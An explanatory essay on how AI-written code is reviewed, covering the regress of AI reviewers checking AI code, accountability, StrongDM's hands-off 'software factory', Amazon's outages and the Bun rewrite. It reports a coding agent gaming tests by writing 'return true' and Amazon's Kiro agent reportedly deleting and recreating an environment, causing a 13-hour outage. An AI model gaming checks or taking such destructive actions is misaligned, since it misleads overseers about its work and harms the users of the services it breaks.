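# Human Review of AI-Generated Code and the Problem of Who Reviews the Reviewers

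## What is code review, and what is the regress?

Code review is the inspection of a change to software by someone or something other than its author, before or soon after the change takes effect. For most of its history, the reviewer was another programmer. AI systems now write a large part of the world's new software, at some companies most of it, and they produce it faster than people can read it. Companies therefore increasingly have a second AI system review the first one's code. The second system also makes mistakes, so its reviews need checking for the same reason the first system's code did, and it isn't obvious where this regress ends.

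There are two different worries here: how anyone can know that a piece of code is right, and who is accountable if it is wrong and somebody loses money or gets hurt. People confuse the two partly because a single click on an "approve" button often has to address both.

### The path of a change

Take an invented but ordinary case. Customers of an online shop have discovered that they can enter the same discount code twice on one order. An engineer describes the fault in a sentence or two to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps with little human guidance. How little varies a good deal. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a range that runs from a developer approving every single action to an agent that takes a bug report and submits a finished change. The shop's agent works near the second end. It searches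 the code, finds the few lines that apply discounts, rewrites them and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review, with the new lines set against the old. (Engineers at Meta call this a diff.)

Automated tests usually come first. They run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a $50 order with one 10% discount code should come to $45. A test of one small piece of the program is called a unit test, and a large project has thousands of them. The agent has probably added a test for the double discount, which helps. But if the agent misunderstood the request, the fix and the test are likely to share the same misunderstanding, and the test will then pass even though the fix is wrong.

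Static analysis runs at about the same time. Without running the code, it checks for known danger signs, such as a database query that includes whatever a customer typed.

Then a colleague or an AI reviewer checks the change. An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. The reviewer raises questions the tests left out, such as whether "SPRING10" counts as the same code as "spring10", or what happens to a customer who is entitled to use two different codes. The agent revises the change, the reviewer approves it, and the engineer merges it, which means accepting it into the team's shared code. Meta calls this "landing" the change.

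The shop still doesn't give the new version to everybody at once. In a staged release, perhaps 1% of customers get it first, then 10%, then the rest, while monitoring tracks measures such as errors per minute and abandoned checkouts. If abandoned checkouts jump, the engineers roll the change back, which means returning to the previous version. By then there has been a production incident, a failure that affects a running service or its users. These last stages are checks too, but they test the code on live customers, and a rollback doesn't fix the orders that already went wrong.

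*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes leaving Google's Gemini 4 Argon model unattended for 11 hours to find and fix whatever slowed down one of the company's open-source projects. The project has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 unit tests. The engineers shipped two of the optimizations and rejected four in review. The work cut one preparation step by about 40% in long sessions, but even with so many tests, the engineers still had to judge each change.

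### What review has been for

The programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, traces code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a method of formal inspection. Participants had set roles (moderator, reader, recorder), worked from checklists and kept measurements. By Beck's account, hardly anyone used the method, because it was too much work. Programmers kept Fagan's central insight, that other people see problems in your code that you can't, but dropped most of the procedure. Open-source software then strengthened the case for review, because the people who ran a project received changes from strangers, often in other time zones, whom they had no particular reason to trust.

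Code review today is mostly a short exchange on a web page. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sums up earlier research as showing brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. Programmers call the fastest approvals LGTM, short for "looks good to me". Beck admits that he has approved changes without having time to understand them, and that he has watched colleagues do the same for his, with some relief and some unease. In many places, human review was already cursory before AI began to overwhelm it.

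People usually think of code review as a way to find faults. Beck lists three other purposes: spreading knowledge across a team, maintaining shared ownership of the code, and keeping standards consistent. For example, the colleague who read the discount fix can repair it when its author is on holiday.

Review also ensures that no one person can change a system alone, a purpose that is missing from Beck's list but matters a great deal to banks and to anyone who worries about security. It's the same idea as requiring a second signature on a large payment. It protects against dishonest employees and stolen passwords as well as honest mistakes, and it works even when the second person is only middling at spotting bugs, as long as they would object to something plainly odd.

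An AI reviewer serves some of these purposes much better than others. It can look for faults and enforce a naming rule on every change, but when it reviews another machine's work, no person learns anything about the code. And if the same engineer instructs the agent and approves its pull request, the record may show an author and a reviewer even though only one person was involved.

Beck ran into a version of this problem while working alone with a coding agent. He couldn't act as the reviewer because he was already the author, and he had no colleague with the time or the background. He came to want review for two narrower reasons: to learn whether a change did what he had intended, and to notice when the program's structure was getting too tangled for him or the agent to modify safely. He now uses an AI reviewer from CodeRabbit, which sponsors his newsletter. He calls it "a very thorough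 checklist that can read code" but would rather have a human partner.

### How much code AI writes

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

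EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the software industry. The closest figure it gives comes from a survey by the company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

GitHub counts pull requests instead. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September total was 110 million agent-drafted requests, about six times the March number. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers uploaded code to the site 17.9 billion times over the whole year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even before that surge, *Agentic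 Much?* estimates, 22% to 29% of projects were using coding agents in February 2026, based on a sample of 128,018 projects.

These figures measure different things (lines, requests, projects), and none of them measures the quality of the code. But quantity matters for review, because a reviewer has to read the code whether or not it's good. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

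### The regress of checking

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Code that AI writes needs review, because it can look right and be wrong.
2. People can't review all of it.
3. So AI reviews it.
4. But the AI reviewer can also be wrong, so its reviews need review, and step 2 applies again.

This is the regress of checking: each check can itself be wrong, so it seems to need another check.

The first step is hardly controversial. The second is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is fairly good. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output, and the economists attribute the loss to review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more to read, reviews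 took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

AI companies are short of human review time too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from an agent waiting for human input. These figures don't show how much a person can review well or how many faults careful reviewers catch, which are measured separately.

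The third step has already happened. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories with at least a modest following. About 61% got no review, and of the reviewed ones, 59% had only AI reviewers. These figures imply that humans reviewed roughly one in six of the total.

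In repositories with pull requests from both AI agents and humans, human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' requests and about 31% of the humans'. The same data therefore don't support the conclusion that people approve AI code with little scrutiny while inspecting each other's carefully. The reviewers' comments did differ. About a quarter of those on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool to fix or rerun something, while nearly all of those on human-written changes were ordinary review remarks, a category that includes "lgtm" and "thanks".

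The fourth step follows because AI reviewers miss things. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. That's impressive, given that the company's own engineers had missed them all, but the automated reviewer would still have missed about two thirds.

The regress existed before AI review. Human reviewers were always fallible, and hardly any company appointed a second reviewer to check the first. People had simply agreed to stop at a colleague's approval. They had some grounds for this, since the colleague knew the system, had a reputation to lose, and would be around when something broke. AI review has removed that stopping place, or at least made it impractical to use for every change.

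Any such chain must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something that people accept without a further check. Philosophers have known this since antiquity from the parallel puzzle about reasons for belief.

An endless chain of reviewers is impossible in practice, because every check takes time and money and the software ships at some point. A team can still approximate one by adding another reviewer after every incident without ever deciding how much review is enough.

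Circular review is more common. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded. The review isn't entirely circular, because a session counts as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent, which adds some evidence from people. Still, a blind spot shared by the coder and the judge would raise the score.

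In the company's study of past incidents, the chain of review stopped at bugs that had already broken a running service, so no further reviewer had to confirm that they were bugs. That evidence comes too late for the people affected. The chain can also stop at a machine-checked mathematical proof or a regulator's list of required tests, but it probably stops most often because the deadline has arrived. Every chain that ends in running software has stopped somewhere, so the question worth debating is whether that stopping point deserves trust.

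### Knowing and answering

There is also a regress of accountability. Each person or body that answers for code relies on another, so it is unclear who is ultimately accountable. Either regress can be resolved while the other remains unresolved.

If the online shop's discount fix charges 4,000 customers twice, the engineers can replay the orders, find the faulty line and reproduce the double charge at will. Nobody needs another reviewer to know that the code is wrong, so the regress of checking ends. The shop will presumably refund its customers, but it is unclear who will ultimately bear the loss. The managers blame the engineer who approved the change. The engineer relied on an AI reviewer, which had flagged no problem. The firm that sells the AI reviewer makes customers contractually responsible for whatever they merge, and it rents the underlying model from a laboratory on similar terms.

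Suppose the owner of a one-person payroll service promises by contract to make good any wrong payslip, and has insurance to back the promise. A coding agent rewrites the tax calculation overnight, and the owner puts it into service the next morning without reading it. Every client knows whom to call if something goes wrong, but nobody, including the owner, knows whether the payslips are right. A bigger insurance policy wouldn't help with that, because somebody would still have to check the calculations.

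## Who has said human review is not enough, and what did they do next?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, programmers and companies repeatedly said that human review was not enough for AI-written code. They largely agreed on the problem but chose opposing remedies. The maintainers of one programming language refused AI-written code, a security company banned human review, and Amazon reportedly demanded more human review.

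### A 13,000-line change

In November 2025, Joel Reymont sent the maintainers of the OCaml programming language a pull request of about 13,000 lines. It added support for DWARF, a standard format that helps programmers trace a fault in a running program back to the source code. The blogger joshua stein (2025) quoted Reymont's account of the work: "I did not write a single line of code but carefully shepherded AI". About one of the AI's choices, Reymont wrote, "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

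21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* gives three reasons the maintainers turned the change down: doubts about copyright, a shortage of reviewers, and a poor fit with the project's practices. The engineer Addy Osmani writes in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) that nobody had time for a change that size, though the code wasn't necessarily bad, and that AI code is "more taxing" to review than human code. Extra reviewers would have helped with the shortage but couldn't have settled who owned the copyright.

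Refusing code is also a remedy, since it keeps the volume down to what people can read. A maintainer of a package for the Julia language refused another huge AI-written change. In the forum thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, the maintainer invites the contributor to come back with small, separate changes, and to read and understand them before submitting. OCaml hasn't banned AI either. A poster in a later thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, describes its policy as fairly lenient and "merit-based", and mentions a core maintainer who sometimes uses AI for tests.

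Kent Beck makes the more general complaint that review needs a colleague with attention to spare. He says pull requests already sat for days before AI arrived, and by the time somebody noticed a structural problem, the team had built three more features on top of it. Coding agents then made the shortage of attention impossible to ignore.

Osmani would put more of the work on the author, who should state each pull request's purpose in a sentence or two, include evidence that the change works (test results, screenshots, logs), say how risky it is and which parts AI wrote, and point the reviewer to one or two places that need human judgment. On a team, a person still signs off. Changes that touch logins, payments or secrets also get a human security review.

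### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can access which company systems. On February 6, 2026, its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) announced in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that a three-person team was working under rules that barred humans from writing or reviewing code.

McCarthy's stated reason is that the models had improved, not that human reviewers miss faults. McCarthy says that starting in late 2024, an agent that worked on a task for a long time accumulated correct work rather than errors. The "hands off" line in the team's charter was at first "just a hunch", and the team set out to see how far they could take it.

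The agent made little progress until the team added tests, and then it took a shortcut by writing "return true", which makes a function give the same answer for every input. For example, if a function should decide whether a user may open a file, and the only test uses someone who has permission, a function that always returns "true" will pass the test but let everyone open the file.

The team's answer was a substitute for review that works roughly as follows.

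1. People write a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. StrongDM's *The Principles* accepts a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program as a starting point.
2. People also define scenarios, which are stories of somebody using the finished product from start to finish. The team keeps them where the coding agents can't see them, because an agent can rewrite a visible test to match its code, or write code that passes that test and nothing else. McCarthy compares them to the examples that machine-learning researchers hold back from training, to find out whether a model has learned anything general.
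3. Agents write the program. Nobody reads it. StrongDM's *Techniques* treats the code as opaque, like the millions of numbers inside a trained AI model, and infers whether it is correct only from what it does.
4. The program runs through the scenarios against replicas of the outside services it depends on, such as Okta (which manages logins), Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in a live service.
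5. An AI model judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.
6. The results go back to the agents, which revise the program until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

If the AI judge approves 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. In the other 30, users might have seen an ugly error message, or dismissed employees might still have been able to open the payroll. The score would be the same in either case. McCarthy's declaration doesn't set a pass mark or report how many faults got through.

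*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025, when it was three months old and already had working replicas of half a dozen services. Coding agents had built them from each service's public documentation for programmers. Jay Taylor, who created the replicas, later explained that the target was full compatibility with the popular code libraries that customers use to connect to the real service. That standard is sensible because it comes from outside the team, but it can't reveal errors in behavior the libraries never use. A coding agent that misreads the documentation may also make the same mistake in both the replica and the product.

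Hiding the scenarios deals with agents that write code to fit the test, but not with an AI judge that has the same blind spots as the AI author. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticizes this circularity. Willison admired the method but thought security software was the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unread AI code. McCarthy also suggested that each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI, and Willison found the approach much less interesting at $20,000 a month per engineer.

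People now apply their judgment to the scenarios instead of the code, and they can still get it wrong. If nobody writes a scenario in which an employee changes departments and should lose access to the old files, a high score is no evidence that the software handles that case correctly.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, presented a joint product for companies that run their own software factories (Delinea and Yubico, 2026). At a risky step, such as putting new code into service, the automated process stops until a person who is physically present approves the step with a key. The two companies call this "human-gated deployment". It provides proof that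 a particular person approved the step, but that person doesn't have to read the code, and the product doesn't mean that StrongDM's team went back to reading code.

An OpenAI team had meanwhile made human review optional. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes agents that review their own changes, request reviews from other agents and keep revising until every AI reviewer approves. The team made this change because it had limited capacity for review. According to team member Lopopolo, as reported by the software company Tessl, pull requests began to arrive faster than the team could review them when a third engineer joined. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, notes that the team had built a product of more than a million lines in five months. It argues that a good system should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily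 trying to eliminate it.

### Amazon's disputed rule

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's retail site showed customers the wrong delivery times. On March 5, shoppers couldn't check out for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported losses as 120,000 orders in the first outage and 6.3 million in the second.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* drew on an internal email and a briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

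*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that no such sign-off requirement existed, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In its public statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But it also said that the cause "was unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one engineer's error spread too far. Both claims can be true only if "cause" refers to the spread of the damage and not to the original mistake.

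*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting. The reference may have been deleted because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

Amazon seems to have tightened its controls. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks for critical changes. If those rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring much more sign-off.

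Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, says Amazon traced some of the failures to a missing or bypassed rule requiring two people to authorize a change. Those failures are evidence that Amazon skipped a check, but we can't tell from them how many faults the second person would have caught. Amazon also planned longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed automatic rules and others on AI agents.

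### Killing the code review

In *How to Kill the Code Review*, published in March, Ankit Jain, whose company Aviator sells tools to software teams, argues that reviewers couldn't keep up even when people wrote the code, and that review wasn't universal until about 2012 to 2014 (Jain, 2026). He proposes replacing it with five layers of checks, labeled compare, guardrails, criteria, permission and verification, so that one layer should catch a fault that another misses. In a later talk, Jain said that an AI reviewer isn't enough alone, and that teams should turn recurring review comments into automatic checks and compare the evidence about a change with its purpose.

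Aviator's *How to kill the code review*, a follow-up published on July 22, 2026, repeated that review is no longer a workable quality gate. In *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die*, Alex Looney blames code review for slowing teams down, and the volume of reviews for worse code, more outages and exhausted engineers.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the reasons behind these opinions by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to discard the irrelevant ones, and kept the roughly 9,100 from 2025 and 2026. From these they drew a random sample of 3,100. Three AI coders then labeled the claims in each document and had to support every label with a verbatim quotation. One read neutrally, one looked for ways AI might erode review, and one looked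 for ways AI might strengthen it. From the resulting 4,838 labels, the researchers built by hand a map of 26 factors and 67 causal relationships between them.

Several of the causal claims concern workload. When agents produce more code, reviewers read each change less closely and miss more. The load also wears down their motivation, so they read even less closely. Other claims concern the code itself. AI code looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful, and nobody can explain why it was written that way, so reviewers have to work out what it was meant to do before they can judge it.

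The map also includes a feedback loop: reviewers learn by reading closely, so a team that skims its reviews today will have less skilled reviewers later, who will understand their own system less well. Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, and about whether formal review policies slow teams down. The researchers suggest that they disagreed about policies because one that sends only risky changes to a human can shorten the wait, while one that covers every change lengthens it.

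These are hypotheses drawn from what people wrote, and the study didn't test them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that enthusiasts and vendors are overrepresented and that AI may have written some of the documents. Still, the map explains how one engineer can find that agents sped up review while another finds that they reduced it to a formality, since different parts of the same mechanism may dominate in their teams.

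The researchers also tracked human review of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. However, 40.1% of the agents' requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human requests had no independent reader. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings are compatible because more changes may be getting a review while each review gets more cursory.

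### The argument in premises

The declarations share an argument, though few of them state all of it.

1. AI-written code has faults that matter.
2. People can't read all of it.
3. Reading it wouldn't find all the faults.
4. So human review alone can't establish that AI-written code is right.

The conclusion requires premise 1 and either premise 2 or premise 3. For premise 1, Osmani cites estimates that about 45% of AI-generated code contains security flaws and that logic errors are 1.75 times as common in it as in human code. Such figures date quickly as models improve, but the number of faults also depends on how much code is merged. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so the rate of faults would have to fall to an eighth for their number to stay the same.

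Whether Premise 2 holds is partly a choice. The OCaml maintainers could make it false for their project by turning code away, but a company that has paid for coding agents is unlikely to do that. Premise 3 was just as true when people wrote the code, so it can't by itself explain why people now complain so much.

The conclusion that human review is not enough also doesn't justify some of the remedies by itself. A check that misses things can still be worth having. StrongDM's ban follows only if one also assumes that the hidden scenarios catch whatever a human reader would have caught, or that the problems only a reader would catch aren't worth the delay. McCarthy's declaration has no measurements on either point. The argument doesn't justify extra sign-off either, since senior engineers also have limited hours.

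"Not enough" can also mean that nobody can answer for the code. Even if all 13,000 lines of the OCaml change had been perfect, the project would have taken on code that its submitter couldn't explain. Osmani quotes an old IBM training line that "a computer can never be held accountable", and Greg Foster of the code-review company Graphite can't imagine an AI agent replacing an engineer's sign-off. Yubico's hardware key addresses accountability but doesn't find faults, and a better AI reviewer would only help find them.

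### Is there a cycle?

People keep saying that human review is not enough partly because it's nearly always true. After any production incident, somebody can say it, whether the reviewer missed the fault, approved without reading or never saw the change. Commercial interest also contributes, since Aviator, Graphite and Yubico all sell something that fits their diagnosis, and CodeRabbit sponsors Beck's newsletter. And a remedy for missed faults doesn't address the complaint about responsibility, so solving one problem can draw attention to the other.

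Amazon provides the best evidence that code failures lead managers to add sign-off. In December 2025 its cloud division lost a cost-tracking service for 13 hours after its Kiro coding agent, by the Financial Times' account, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access controls instead, but it still made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Retail outages in March led to the 90-day reset, which also added human checking. This doesn't show that the extra sign-off then overloads reviewers and causes more failures. The incidents happened in different divisions, and nothing suggests that the peer review added after December caused the March outages.

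Evidence for renewed overload is weaker. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that extra sign-off would burden a staff that has lost more than 30,000 people since October 2025. That's plausible, but it's inferred from the size of the staff rather than from measured review times. OpenAI's team responded to overload differently, by no longer requiring human review. This record doesn't show any company completing the full cycle. Whether Amazon did depends on how long changes waited for approval during those 90 days and on what its reviewers let through.

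## How much code can people review, and what do they catch?

Two premises in the argument that human review is not enough are that people can't read all the code and that reading it wouldn't find all the faults. We can check the first by measuring how long changes wait for review, and the second by measuring what reviewers let through. The evidence for the first is strong wherever companies use coding agents heavily. The evidence for the second is patchier, and much of it predates coding agents, though several experiments from 2026 look at how people judge code they believe an AI wrote.

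### Reading speed

The usual figures for how fast a person can review code are 20 years old. In May 2006, Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software, finished a study of the Cisco team behind a teleconferencing product. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, is the company's own summary of the study. Over 10 months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. Smart Bear's tool recorded the length of each change, the hours people spent on it and the defects they logged. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

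Smart Bear judged the reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density dropped sharply once a review covered more than about 200 lines, and it was also low when reviewers hurried. The company advised reviewing 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It also advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, well over the 400-line limit, though a few enormous changes may account for much of that average.

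There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Nobody assigned reviewers to read quickly or slowly, so the fast ones may simply have had cleaner code. According to mikeconley.ca, a blog that works through the full study, a "defect" meant any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted as much as a security hole. The blog adds that the logged defects weren't wholly reliable, so the analysts took their defect counts from the discussions in 300 sampled reviews. Still, 400 lines an hour is a reasonable figure for rough planning, though it is probably too high for unfamiliar code.

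### Three times as much to read

The amount of code to review is growing quickly at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code over one year. Each developer also produced 51% more changes a month, and the company attributes more than 80% of that increase to coding agents. Together, these increases mean each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51).

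Developers also review the code, so the amount each of them has to read grows at the same rate. A developer who used to review colleagues' code for five hours a week, at 400 lines an hour, would now need more than 15 hours to cover everything at the same pace. With only five hours, the developer would have to leave about two thirds of the code unread or read roughly 1,240 lines an hour, which is above the speed at which Smart Bear concluded that nobody was looking at the code. Some of the new lines, such as repetitive tests, are presumably easy to review, so the extra work may be less than this estimate.

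Adams and colleagues do see signs of strain, as the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that automatically reviews and lands lower-risk changes. A growing queue shows that reviewers are short of time, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read the changes they review.

### A million lines in 11 days

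The most extreme example so far is the rewriting of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. It took 11 days. (Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.)

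A reviewer would have had to read the new code, which is longer than the 535,000 lines people often give as the size of the job. That figure counts the old program without its comments.

| Code | Lines | Hours to read at 400 lines an hour | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Zig program | 535,496 | about 1,340 | 167 |
| New Rust program | about 780,000 | 1,950 | 244 |
| Lines added by the merged pull request | 1,009,272 | about 2,520 | 315 |

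So one careful reader would need about a working year to read the new program. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take more than three hours to read. Someone who read day and night for all 11 days would have finished about 14% of the program.

Sumner relied mainly on other checks:

1. Bun already had a large test suite, written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual comparisons. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them.
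2. For each piece of new code, two more copies of Claude acted as reviewers. They received the change without the author's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
3. When the reviewers or tests kept turning up the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed the instructions that produced the code and let the agents redo the work.
4. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the old and new code by eye.

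The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all since fixed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An assertion is a statement that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Bun's Zig code, whatever was inside an assertion always ran. Claude translated some assertions into a Rust version that disappears from the copy that users get, along with everything inside it. One of them contained a step that the live-reload feature needed, so the feature worked in the developers' copy but broke in certain cases for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines side by side could easily approve the translation if they were tired or didn't know this quirk of Rust. Spending 1,950 hours reading the code may well not have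 prevented all 19 regressions.

A translation is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program already defines the right behavior. A team building a new payroll system has no old program to compare against. Rust also reduced the amount of code people need to read for memory errors. About 27,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully enforce its memory rules, and most of the remaining memory errors in the Rust code would probably involve those lines. A person could read them in about 68 hours.

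### How many changes people look at

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written GitHub pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests, and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Of those that were reviewed, 10.1% were reviewed only by humans and 31.1% by both humans and AI. Humans were therefore the only reviewers for about 4% of the 33,596.

In the repositories that had requests from both agents and humans, the human-written ones went unreviewed slightly more often.

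| In the same repositories | Written by agents | Written by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by humans only (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by humans and AI (share of those reviewed) | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Reviewed by AI only (share of those reviewed) | 57.6% | 52.9% |

The rate of review depends heavily on the project and hardly at all on the author. Subtracting the shared repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 agent-written requests, about 74% of which had no review. Many of these may come from projects in which one person works with an agent and has nobody else to ask, although this can't be determined from the data. Human-written requests were about three times as likely as agent-written ones to have only human reviewers.

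A change that a maintainer reads closely and merges without comment counts as "no review" in this data, so the true share of unread changes must be lower than 61%, by an unknown amount. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Review habits may have changed too, since Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' requests had become much more common by early 2026. None of these counts measure whether the reviewers found anything.

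### What reviewers miss

Ordinary review records can't show how many faults people miss, because nobody knows how many the code contained. To measure this, researchers give people code with known faults.

In older experiments, reviewers often missed security flaws. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, including places where an attacker could slip commands into the database or run code in another user's browser. None of the developers found all seven. In a later experiment with 146 participants, the code failed to check what users typed in. Participants found this flaw much more easily when the code made a familiar kind of attack visible. More of them found it after being prompted to look again, but many still couldn't when there was no familiar attack to recognize.

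Most changes that come out of everyday review make the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation. Only about 15% affect how the program works, according to earlier research summarized in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). The maintenance changes are useful, but they won't stop the shop in the earlier example from accepting a discount code twice.

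These results are old and concern human-written code. The best recent evidence on wrong approvals comes from Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a code change with a proposed revision, and to accept or reject the revision. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. The researchers also varied whether they labeled the revision as coming from a human or an AI, and controlled for whether it was correct.

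Reviewers of the complex code accepted wrong revisions significantly more often. There was no good statistical evidence that the label affected their decisions, or that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. If these results carry over to real projects, a reviewer's approval is least reliable for complicated code, where a team most wants a second opinion, and warning reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not help much.

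Khojah and colleagues examined the same question with an eye tracker. Their 32 participants, from 20 organizations, reviewed four short Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to 10 minutes for each. People had written all the original code before October 2021, but the researchers labeled some parts as the work of an invented AI tool, "CodeForgeAI", and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each part carried the label for some participants and not for others, to keep differences in the code's difficulty from skewing the comparison.

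Participants looked longer at the labeled parts, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. Longer looks may still be useful, since earlier research linked time spent looking at faulty code with the number of bugs found. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but, as they told participants, didn't score performance. The study therefore shows that the label increased attention, but not whether the extra attention helped participants find faults.

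### Do people trust AI code too much?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it themselves would have shown that it was wrong. If reviewers have this bias, they will miss faults in AI-written code more often than equally serious faults in human-written code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they start out trusting AI-written changes less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

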